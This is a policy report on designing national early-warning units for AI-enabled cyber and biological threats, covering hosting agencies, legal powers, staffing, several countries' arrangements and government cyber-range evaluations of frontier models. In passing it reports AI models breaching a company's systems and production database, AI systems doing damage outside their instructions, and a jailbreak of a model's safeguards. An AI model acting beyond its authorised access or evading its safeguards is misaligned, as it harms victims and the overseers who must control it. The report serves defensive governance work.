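# National early-warning units for AI-enabled cyber and biological threats: how to design, run and judge them

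## What a national AI threat observatory does

A national AI threat observatory is a government unit, or set of units, that watches for cyber and biological threats that AI makes possible, cheaper, faster or larger, and warns the people who can reduce the harm. The threat may come from a person who uses an AI system for an attack, or from an AI system that does damage outside its instructions. In both cases, the observatory has to work closely with developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and operators (the organisations that run power, water, hospitals, banking and telecoms).

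An observatory is a function that governments usually spread across several bodies, most of which had other work before AI became a concern. An AI testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to measure what they could do if misused. A national cyber agency, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helps organisations defend their networks and tells them which weaknesses to fix. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) lets organisations in one sector, such as electricity or banking, exchange information about threats. An intelligence service finds out, often by secret means, who intends harm and how they are pursuing it. A public health agency detects disease outbreaks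 and organises the medical response.

### One function, several bodies

Britain has spread this work across several bodies and is trying to bring it together. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that in October 2026 the government promised another £120m for AISI, £70m for a vulnerability centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure, and £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab. One of the lab's first jobs is to help detect biological threats earlier. But the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes it as an independent non-profit, so its scientists will have to pass any signal they detect outside the lab before an official can act on it.

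The same month, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside his agency. CNA reported in *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* that the centre will produce "all-source assessments", which combine secret intelligence with all other kinds of evidence, to separate real dangers from hype. It draws on AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, and its remit includes terrorism, hostile states and biological weapons. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe, adds that McCallum wants the centre to prevent agencies from reaching conflicting assessments, and that the government will decide how to respond. The centre covers almost as many subjects as a single national unit would, but its powers are narrower because its announced task is to assess threats. Other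 governments may have similar undisclosed cells.

American arrangements are more scattered. Besides CAISI and CISA, the US has Gold Eagle, a group through which agencies and AI companies coordinate on cyber vulnerabilities (ICT Business, *US Launches AI Threat Coordination Group*). The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats has its own Office of Threat Assessment, but it differs from an observatory because the bureau's tools are those of foreign policy (Security Today, *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, 2026).

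It is debatable whether spreading this work across agencies is a defect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends AI-specific monitoring and response teams inside the existing cyber, biosecurity and security agencies, which would put the people who notice a threat next to the people who must deal with it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for a new standing body, an AI Threat Fusion Center, because Hersman thinks existing ones lack the classified channels and cleared staff to share intelligence with AI companies. The two proposals can be partly reconciled, since a country can leave action with many agencies and still give one body the job of moving information between them. Either way, the country needs a route for warnings that everybody knows before the first one arrives.

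### From finder to defender

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) sets out such a route for the United States. The policy memo, written by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and published by the Federation of American Scientists, was inspired by coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can be fixed before anyone publishes it. The memo applies this approach to dual-use capabilities, which are abilities of an AI model that serve both legitimate work and serious harm.

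In the memo's scheme, a finder is whoever first notices the danger. This will usually be the developer's own staff, but it can also be government evaluators, hired testers or independent researchers. A coordinator receives the report, judges how serious it is and sends it to those who need it. A defender is anyone who can reduce the harm, including agencies and the developer itself, which can restrict access to its model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), the longer research report behind the memo, drew on interviews with 66 experts. It adds companies that rent out computing power, which can refuse to host a model, and companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders.

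In the memo's worked example, staff at an AI company find during development that a new model can detect, identify and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems without human help. They worry that someone could use this ability to attack critical infrastructure, so they report it to the government coordinator. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, the lead agency for AI-enabled cyber threats to infrastructure. CISA independently confirms that the model can find certain types of weakness in some legacy systems, meaning old technology still in use. It then signs a priority contract with the developer and the infrastructure companies, under which they regularly run the model on these systems and patch the weaknesses it finds.

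*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a similar scenario but takes it further. Here the developer makes the discovery partway through a training run, CISA alerts the National Security Council, and the developer tightens security around the model. A year later, a hostile state builds a model of about the same strength and uses it to attack American infrastructure. The attack has minimal effect because defenders have already found and patched the major weaknesses.

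The scheme depends on that year because it succeeds only if defenders close the holes before attackers get the capability. For that, hostile actors must either not yet know that the capability exists or be unable to get hold of a system that has it. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, make it harder to keep such a system out of their hands. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that these models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. At the short end of that range, the defenders would have had less than half the time that the story gives them.

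The memo was also written in 2024, and circumstances have changed since. Kraprayoon and colleagues saw "no immediate concern" that the models of the time could meaningfully help malicious actors threaten national security, so they proposed a small office, with an initial budget of $8 million, that would act as a fire alarm and grow if more concrete evidence appeared. They also relied on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report certain test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. They warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts the model to AI systems that companies use internally and notes that neither the Bureau nor CAISI has a mandate to receive compulsory reports of AI incidents.

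Events in 2026 made the lack of immediate concern out of date, at least in cyber. By Hersman's account, Anthropic held back the release of its model Mythos because it judged the model's cyber abilities too hazardous, and first gave defenders controlled access through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. So far this resembles the memo's example. But on 12 June the US government forced the company to take down Mythos and a safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). It restored access on 30 June, after the two sides reached an agreement. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* describes the government's order more narrowly, as a block on access by foreign nationals.

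Hersman complains that government and industry had no shared factual basis and made up the rules as they went. A coordinator probably would not have ended the dispute over how much the jailbreak mattered, but it could at least have given both sides the same test results. A coordinator alone is not enough because, as Mehta stresses, discovering a risk is different from acting on it. He proposes that groups of defenders agree on their immediate steps, such as isolating a network or revoking access, before any report arrives.

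### Four kinds of warning

Kraprayoon and colleagues limited their scheme to capabilities. They thought governments should also share information about incidents, attackers and vulnerabilities, but through other processes. A national observatory has to handle all of these, and their requirements are quite different.

A capability warning is a notice that a model can now do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. In June 2026 the signals intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly issued one. The Decoder reported that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months rather than years. The evidence for such a warning comes mostly from tests, so developers and testing institutes have it first. If the model is still unreleased, there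 may be weeks or months to repeat the tests, but there is far less time after release. It makes sense to use the time before release to repeat them, because a false alarm leads defenders to prepare for the wrong thing.

A warning of hostile activity concerns what people are doing. For example, LBC reported in *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* that McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. The actor may be a known group, or an unidentified user whose requests to a model form a worrying pattern. Intelligence services can learn about a suspect's intentions and associates, while developers can see how the suspect uses their models, so each may have only part of the evidence. The time available to respond depends on how fast the plot is moving, and may be only days. These warnings often go to few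 recipients, because a broad announcement might alert the suspects.

The unit can warn about a software flaw without knowing of any attacker. When researchers discovered critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites depend on, the UK government and other organisations took some sites offline as a precaution. Nobody had reported a successful attack when Eastern Eye published its report, but the episode renewed worries that AI could expose long-hidden flaws to attackers. Such warnings start with security researchers and software makers. Each warning must specify the exact product, version and remedy. Once the flaw is public, the warning must reach system owners within hours or days, because attackers can read the same notice.

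Last, the unit deals with incidents already under way. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that a combination of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. The best sources in such a case are the victim's and the developer's records. Other organisations need to know at once whether the same thing could be happening to them, so the unit has to issue a warning before it has all the facts and correct it later. Getting the facts is also difficult. British ministers are still considering how to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported, and Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that any duty to report might fall only on the operators who suffer an attack. In a case like Hugging Face, the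 victim would then have to report to the unit, but the unit would have to ask the developer for its information.

One event can require several warnings. The Hugging Face breach was an incident for the company, evidence of a capability for everyone who tests models, and possibly a sign that others with similar systems share a flaw. A unit that files it under a single heading will probably warn only one of these groups.

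### How biological warning differs from cyber warning

Most of these examples concern cyber threats, because there is more experience with them. Hersman observes that cyber attacks are common and fairly predictable, and that organisations already have ways of sharing at least the unclassified information about them. Biological cases are rare, and government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about them. McCallum described AI's effect on bioweapons as "not yet realised", but said it was the form of misuse to which he gives the most weight.

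This rarity is fortunate, but it makes the work harder. A cyber team can compare last month's warnings with last month's attacks to learn which indicators work, while a biological team has almost no attacks to compare against and must rely on tests of AI models, which are difficult to interpret. Hersman cites a benchmark on which models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists as of 2025, but notes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports from the same year, one by the US National Academies and one by the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that making a biological threat with the AI systems of the time still took substantial expertise, but they conveyed very different levels of urgency, in part because the National Academies examined specialised design tools and RAND examined general language models. Those systems are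 now more than a year old, so the shared conclusion needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it.

The time between signal and harm also differs between cyber and biological threats. Someone with a working exploit and a reachable target can attack the same day, while someone with AI-generated advice about a pathogen still has to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. These steps may give a biological unit more time than a cyber unit before an attack, and each may leave a trace, such as an order to a DNA company. After an attack, the biological unit may have less time than it needs, because infected people can feel well for days, the first cases may look like ordinary illness, and a contagious disease keeps spreading while officials identify it.

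Defence can also move faster against cyber threats than against biological ones. A software maker can offer a patch to every customer at once, even if operators of old equipment are slow to install it, and AI can help to find what needs patching. Two British pilot schemes with frontier AI have already helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, according to ITPro. A vaccine or treatment has to be discovered, tested, manufactured and distributed. AI may shorten some of this, which is one aim of the British AI Biosecurity Lab, but the skills of attack and defence overlap less than in cyber, where finding an unknown flaw takes the same skill whether one means to exploit it or repair it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* cautions that some dangerous capabilities will have no defensive use. A biological warning is therefore most useful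 when it comes early enough for somebody to block a step, for instance by screening DNA orders or restricting access to a model.

Publication is the cybersecurity practice that transfers worst to biological threats. Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw normally ends with publishing the details, because a fix exists, the details help slower organisations protect themselves, and the danger falls as more machines are patched. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may stay usable for years, and most readers couldn't use it to protect anyone. Specialists call the risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard. A public warning about a biological threat may therefore have to state what action is needed, such as watching for certain symptoms, and leave out much of the reason. Hospitals and laboratories then can't weigh the evidence themselves, so whether they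 act will depend on how far they trust the unit that sent the warning.

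## Where to place the unit and what powers and staff to give it

The founder of a unit has to decide early which institution will host it. The host largely determines which laws the unit can use, whom it can hire and what it may publish. Hospitals, software makers and AI companies also judge a warning partly by who sends it. A poor choice is hard to correct later, because people who report dangers get used to one point of contact and one set of promises about what will happen to their information.

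### Choosing a host

The 2024 memo from the Federation of American Scientists compared four American hosts for its coordinator. It favoured a regulator, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. BIS understood AI hardware, knew the companies that rent out computing power and already received developers' test results under Biden's order. It stopped receiving those results when the order ended, and even before then it shared little of them with other agencies.

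A regulator can demand answers, but a company that fears a penalty will let its lawyers write the report. Companies have a concrete reason to fear BIS. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, with BIS's support, used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. A developer that reports a dangerous capability to BIS may therefore be giving the government a reason to restrict its product. If reports arrive just before the deadline and contain only what the form requires, the unit is probably too close to the enforcers.

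A standards body has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The memo's second candidate was the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is not a regulator, so companies might worry less about what they tell it. CAISI has voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of capabilities that matter for national security, including cyber and biological ones. But it can't compel anyone to act, and other agencies can bypass it. Horizon observes that in Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, NIST's only role is to be consulted. A unit in this position may test a model well and still be left out of the government's decision about it.

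CISA, the memo's candidate among the cyber agencies to host the unit, already ran a system for sharing threat information with the departments responsible for each infrastructure sector. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, also covers counterterrorism, disaster response and protection against chemical and biological weapons, and the department's advisory committees can meet in private. But cyber specialists might treat a biological report like a software flaw and publish its details. An early sign of this problem would be a biological report that waits for days because nobody on duty can understand it.

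The fourth candidate, an emerging technologies office in the Department of Energy, had access to classified test facilities and to the agency that looks after nuclear weapons, but it was much smaller than the alternatives. The department's laboratories may still matter for biology. Horizon thinks they could take over some evaluation work if CAISI shrinks, because they have a large scientific workforce, secure facilities and expertise in biological weapons.

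The memo did not consider an intelligence agency or a finance ministry as host, yet both now have leading roles in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and classified networks, has some of the government's best technical staff and can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about hostile states' activities. OpenAI and others nevertheless argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models. One reason to agree is that an agency that spies through software flaws has an interest in leaving some of them unrepaired, so a researcher who reports a flaw may wonder whether anyone will repair it. The other problem is the host's habit of secrecy, which defeats the unit's purpose if the engineers at a water company receive a warning without enough detail to act on, or if only their one colleague with a security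 clearance receives it.

The main argument for placing the unit in a finance ministry is political weight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and few standards officials could have done that. But the Treasury was new to AI security, and in June Horizon could find little public information about which of its offices would do the work. Its natural contacts are banks, so a founder who chooses a finance ministry should check whether hospitals and small utilities receive warnings as early as banks do.

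The memo's fallback, if the government can't create its own office, is an arm's-length institute. It suggests organisations such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have run federally funded research centres. Such a body may find it easier to pay specialists well and to win the trust of researchers who are wary of the state. But it has no powers, and competing companies that exchange information through it may need protection from antitrust law. Britain has chosen this form for its AI Biosecurity Lab. The arrangement has failed if officials read the institute's findings but none of them has a duty to respond.

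No host on this list is good at everything, and none has run a full AI observatory long enough for its results to settle the choice. The memo's best idea is to separate intake from response, which makes the choice of host less important. One office would receive and route all reports, while specialist agencies would lead working groups on chemical, biological, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats, and on manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the President and the National Security Council. The host would then only need to recognise what a report is about and who should receive it that day, which is much easier than being expert in every field.

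### Legal powers

At a minimum, a unit needs the power to keep what companies tell it confidential. The memo proposes protection for whistleblowers and an exemption from freedom of information requests, which would keep companies' reports from becoming public. It also points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from antitrust law and some kinds of regulatory liability when they share threat information. Without such rules, careful companies will tell the unit very little.

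The unit may also need the power to require reports. The memo would oblige developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the calculations done in training), and would let officials change the threshold as technology changes. A voluntary system is quicker to set up and causes less resentment. But it leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those developers may well have the most to report.

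A unit can also be given the power to make defenders act. CISA can issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. The government now requires agencies to repair certain especially dangerous flaws within three days, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. These directives do not bind private hospitals or power companies, so CISA can offer them only advice and tools. A founder should find out which defenders the unit can command and plan to persuade the rest.

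Whether a unit's powers come from a decree or a statute matters as much as what those powers are. A president or prime minister can create a unit by decree within weeks, but a successor can revoke the decree just as fast, as happened to Biden's reporting rules. A statute takes longer and usually involves compromises, but it gives companies a reason to invest in proper reporting because the duty will probably still exist in five years. It is sensible for a government to start by decree, then ask the legislature for a statute while the unit is still new and popular.

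### Independence

A warning unit has to be able to give its own government unwelcome news. CISA's recent history shows how hard that is for an agency with politically divisive duties. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites a source familiar with Trump's thinking, who said that he associates CISA with Chris Krebs, a former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Officials who wanted to shrink the agency cited alleged censorship in its work on misinformation. These complaints were unrelated to the quality of CISA's cyber warnings, but the warning staff belonged to the same agency.

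The head of the unit also needs some protection from dismissal. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House removed the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in November 2026 after technology outages. Officials have a reason to warn about everything if they expect to be fired after the next failure, and to keep quiet if they expect to be fired for embarrassing a minister. A fixed term helps with both problems, as does a rule that lets the unit publish technical warnings without a minister's approval, provided it tells the minister first.

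Independence from industry is discussed less often but is probably as important. Horizon reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, intervened to delay an earlier version of the June order, and that the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sit on the President's technology council. A unit needs advice from such people because they know things that officials do not. If it cannot compel developers to give it access to their models, it also depends on their cooperation, which makes it awkward for the unit to publish anything that damages one of them. If a unit has issued warnings for several years and never annoyed a developer that gives it access, its independence should be examined more closely.

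Too much distance from ministers also does harm, because a unit can speak freely and still be ignored. An industry source told Axios that CISA was "at the table, not in the game" when the White House discussed its response to Mythos. The unit's head should therefore have a guaranteed place in the meetings where ministers decide what to do.

### Budget

The memo puts the coordinator's initial cost at $8 million a year for between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $80,000 a report if there are 100 and $8,000 if there are 1,000. If a specialist costs the government $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $80,000 buys nearly four months of one specialist's time and $8,000 buys less than two weeks. Two weeks may be enough to read a developer's test results and ask sensible questions about them, but not to repeat the tests on a complicated model.

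The memo's $8 million estimate covers only "triaging and compliance work". It excludes the tests, contract and patching in the memo's own example. It also excludes the rest of an observatory's work, because the memo's scheme covers only capabilities. The same money seems unlikely to fund a desk staffed around the clock as well.

The memo's estimate of report volume is also out of date. It assumed that most early reports would come from 5 to 10 companies, but the two British pilots alone have since found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a much smaller matter than a report on a model's capabilities, and many need only a few minutes of human attention, but a unit that accepts both could exceed the memo's upper limit in its first months. The $8 million is best read as the cost of a highly skilled team that only receives reports and passes them on.

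The United States has so far assigned duties before securing money for them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury made no specific request for 2027 to fund the clearinghouse it has to run. A unit financed this way has to borrow staff from its parent organization, which will want them back in the first crisis.

### Staff and clearances

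People who understand both AI and the field it threatens are scarce, and AI companies pay them well. The memo therefore recommends giving the coordinator flexible pay and direct hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the normal federal hiring process. The unit could also borrow people, as federal agencies do through the Tech Force programme, which places technologists with them for limited periods. The programme hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector in less than a year, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Temporary staff bring current knowledge of the technology, but they may go back to a company whose reports they have read, so the unit needs rules on what they can see and where they can work next. It also needs permanent staff who will remember why past warnings turned out to be wrong when similar ones arrive.

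CISA shows what happens when an agency loses such people quickly. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, close to a third of the workforce, have left or lost their jobs since Trump took office in January 2025. One was David Stern, the main person behind a scheme to notify organisations about ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until they pay. Axios found that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer and did not receive Mythos when other agencies first did. An industry source added that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share intelligence with, a problem that is especially damaging for a warning unit.

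Many of these accounts call for some caution because they come from unnamed sources or from Democrats who oppose the cuts. Axios also notes that some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. The members of Congress who asked the Government Accountability Office in August to investigate said that little was known about the effects. The administration says it is returning the agency to its core work of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. Michael LoSapio, its nominee to lead CISA, said at his confirmation hearing in November that more money does not necessarily mean more security. According to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*, Senator Elissa Slotkin replied that the proposed cuts would hit the programmes that warn utilities and states, and that CISA staff had briefed them in July on a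 threat to water systems.

Rebuilding has been slow. The White House said on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected over 400 more in the coming months. It did not say what the agency's total would then be, as MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* pointed out. In June the Homeland Security Secretary had estimated that filling about 600 posts could take a year. While CISA is trying to hire, the administration's 2027 budget proposal would shrink it. Axios reported in May that the proposal would cut up to $707 million and 766 staff, while MeriTalk in November gave $385 million and about 867 positions. The two sets of figures may measure different things.

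Security clearances add to the delay. In September, about 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for theirs (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A new unit can avoid some of this delay by requiring clearances only for jobs that need secret information. Staff who read developers' test reports or talk to hospitals can often start on unclassified work, while a smaller cleared group deals with the intelligence services. If the founder demands a high clearance for every post, the unit may open while its analysts are still waiting for permission to start.

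A bill that House Democrats introduced in September would require CISA to compare the staff, skills and resources it has with what its duties demand. MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps* lists AI risks, incident response and support for infrastructure among the subjects. The founder of an early-warning unit can make a similar comparison before it opens by writing a name beside each duty, which will show which duties have no one to do them and which people may have too many.

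### The United States in December 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which divided the cyber side of the work. The order centres on "covered frontier models", whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may volunteer these models for government examination before release, but the order bars any reading of these provisions that would create a compulsory licence.

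| Body | Main duties under the order | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps to design the model tests and the voluntary framework | New to AI security; no specific request for clearinghouse funds in 2027 |
| NSA | Helps to design the tests; its director decides which models are "covered" | The tests concern cyber abilities only |
| CISA | Directs the defence of civilian federal systems; helps states and operators to obtain defensive tools | Heavy staff losses; cannot command private operators through its directives |
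| National Cyber Director | Advises on most of the other bodies' tasks | Leads none of the tasks; had only a few dozen staff in June |
| NIST, the parent of CAISI | Advises on the tests and the framework | No part in the final decision on a model |

The division makes some sense because each body does work close to what it already does. But it gives nobody a biological task, and it leaves whoever finds a threat with several places to report it. A developer whose new model can break into power stations might approach the NSA under the voluntary framework, CAISI under an existing agreement, or CISA because it knows the power companies. If the same model could help to make a pathogen, CAISI's mandate would fit best, although Horizon described CAISI's future involvement as uncertain.

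The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats is another point of contact, mainly for threats from abroad. It has offices for cyber security, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment, and it focuses on China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and terrorist organisations. Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* reported at the launch that the department had not disclosed the bureau's budget, its staff numbers or how it would work with CISA and the NSA. In the same article, David Small, a security executive, advised companies to maintain their relationships with CISA because he expected the bureau's diplomats to produce sanctions and treaties before technical help.

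In October Trump put a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" above these bodies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers biosecurity, water, energy, transport and finance, and gives the group 120 days to report. The group is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

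This is the closest the United States has to a single centre for the subject, and it covers the biological side that the June order left out. So far, though, its job is to coordinate and recommend. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress. For now it relies on companies' agreement. On 3 December its members met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

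A more practical criticism concerns CISA. Trump said that the task force would coordinate the government's contacts with infrastructure providers, which is a large part of what CISA does. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted the next day that the agency was absent from the announcement. A month later it was still missing from public discussion of the group, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could stumble in its work with operators. The criticism is persuasive but not conclusive, because the task force is to coordinate with CISA's parent department, among other agencies, and CISA may be contributing through it out of public view. But operators act on warnings from people they know, and a contribution they can't see does little to show them whom to call.

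In November the White House changed the arrangement again, announcing that its cyber teams, including the National Cyber Director's office, would move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. It gave no completion date. It has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as director. *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026) reports that Clayton is filling that post until she takes over. Meanwhile, the Justice Department has set up a task force as its main point of contact with Clayton's group, as *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bracewell, 2026) explains. Because Clayton is in charge of intelligence, his own task force and, for now, the cyber office, information should pass between them easily, but all three also depend on his availability.

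### The United Kingdom

Britain's division of labour is easier to follow. AISI tests models, the NCSC handles cyber defence, MI5's new centre assesses threats, and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider policy work. AISI began as a directorate of the government's technology department. The extra £120m should let it do much more testing. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI and the NCSC are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Ministers fear that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

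The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so it is also a useful test of the objection to hosting a unit in an intelligence agency. It still publishes advice for small businesses and works openly with companies. Britain did this by giving the NCSC its own name, public staff and a clear defensive job, while keeping its access to GCHQ's secrets. The United States could copy this arrangement to use the NSA's talent, although it would not remove the suspicion that the NSA keeps some software flaws secret for its own use.

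Britain's AISI still relies heavily on cooperative agreements with developers for access to models, and ministers are only now considering stronger duties through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A well-funded institute with good relations can learn a great deal this way, but it would be in a weaker position with a company that had something to hide or did not want to do business in Britain.

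### The European Union, Canada and France

The European Union has gone furthest in putting its AI specialists inside a regulator. The European Commission set up its AI Office within its digital department by a decision of January 2024. Under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the office. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. From August 2026 it can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

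Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, supports member states, whose own teams respond to attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 also gives it information that most AI units lack. From September 2026, manufacturers must notify ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. The EU therefore has strong legal powers over both models and software, but it has no intelligence service, because national security remains with the member states. The AI Office can find out what a model is able to do, but it relies on national governments to volunteer information about who is trying to misuse it.

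Canada's arrangement resembles Britain's, but with a smaller budget. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and announced C$50m for it over five years. Its research runs through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. The budget of C$10m a year is close to the memo's price for a coordinator, but the money is for research, and an institute of that size should not be expected to run a warning service as well. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which issues warnings, is part of the country's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment.

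France tried to avoid choosing a host. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, without giving it separate legal status. INESIA links the cyber agency ANSSI with a computer science institute, a measurement laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. ANSSI belongs to that same secretariat and stands apart from the intelligence services, so France separates cyber defence from spying more cleanly than Britain or Canada does. A network like INESIA is quick and cheap to set up, and it puts the experts within reach of the Prime Minister. However, its members keep their own budgets and priorities, so somebody needs the authority to decide whose staff will set aside other work to read a report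 when all of them are busy.

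## Monitoring AI-enabled cyber threats

Evidence of an AI-enabled cyber threat arrives in stages, from tests before a model's release to victims' reports after an attack. Early evidence gives defenders more time but reveals less about whether anyone will attack. A unit therefore needs evidence from every stage and must know how each kind can mislead.

### Capability tests

AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

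These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to get through many machines in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. The attack on this range has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

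In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88%, so luck could explain the whole difference. Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial control systems, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, while the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A unit that tests a model only once, at launch, would miss a change like this.

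AISI measures the pace of progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had time horizons well above both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

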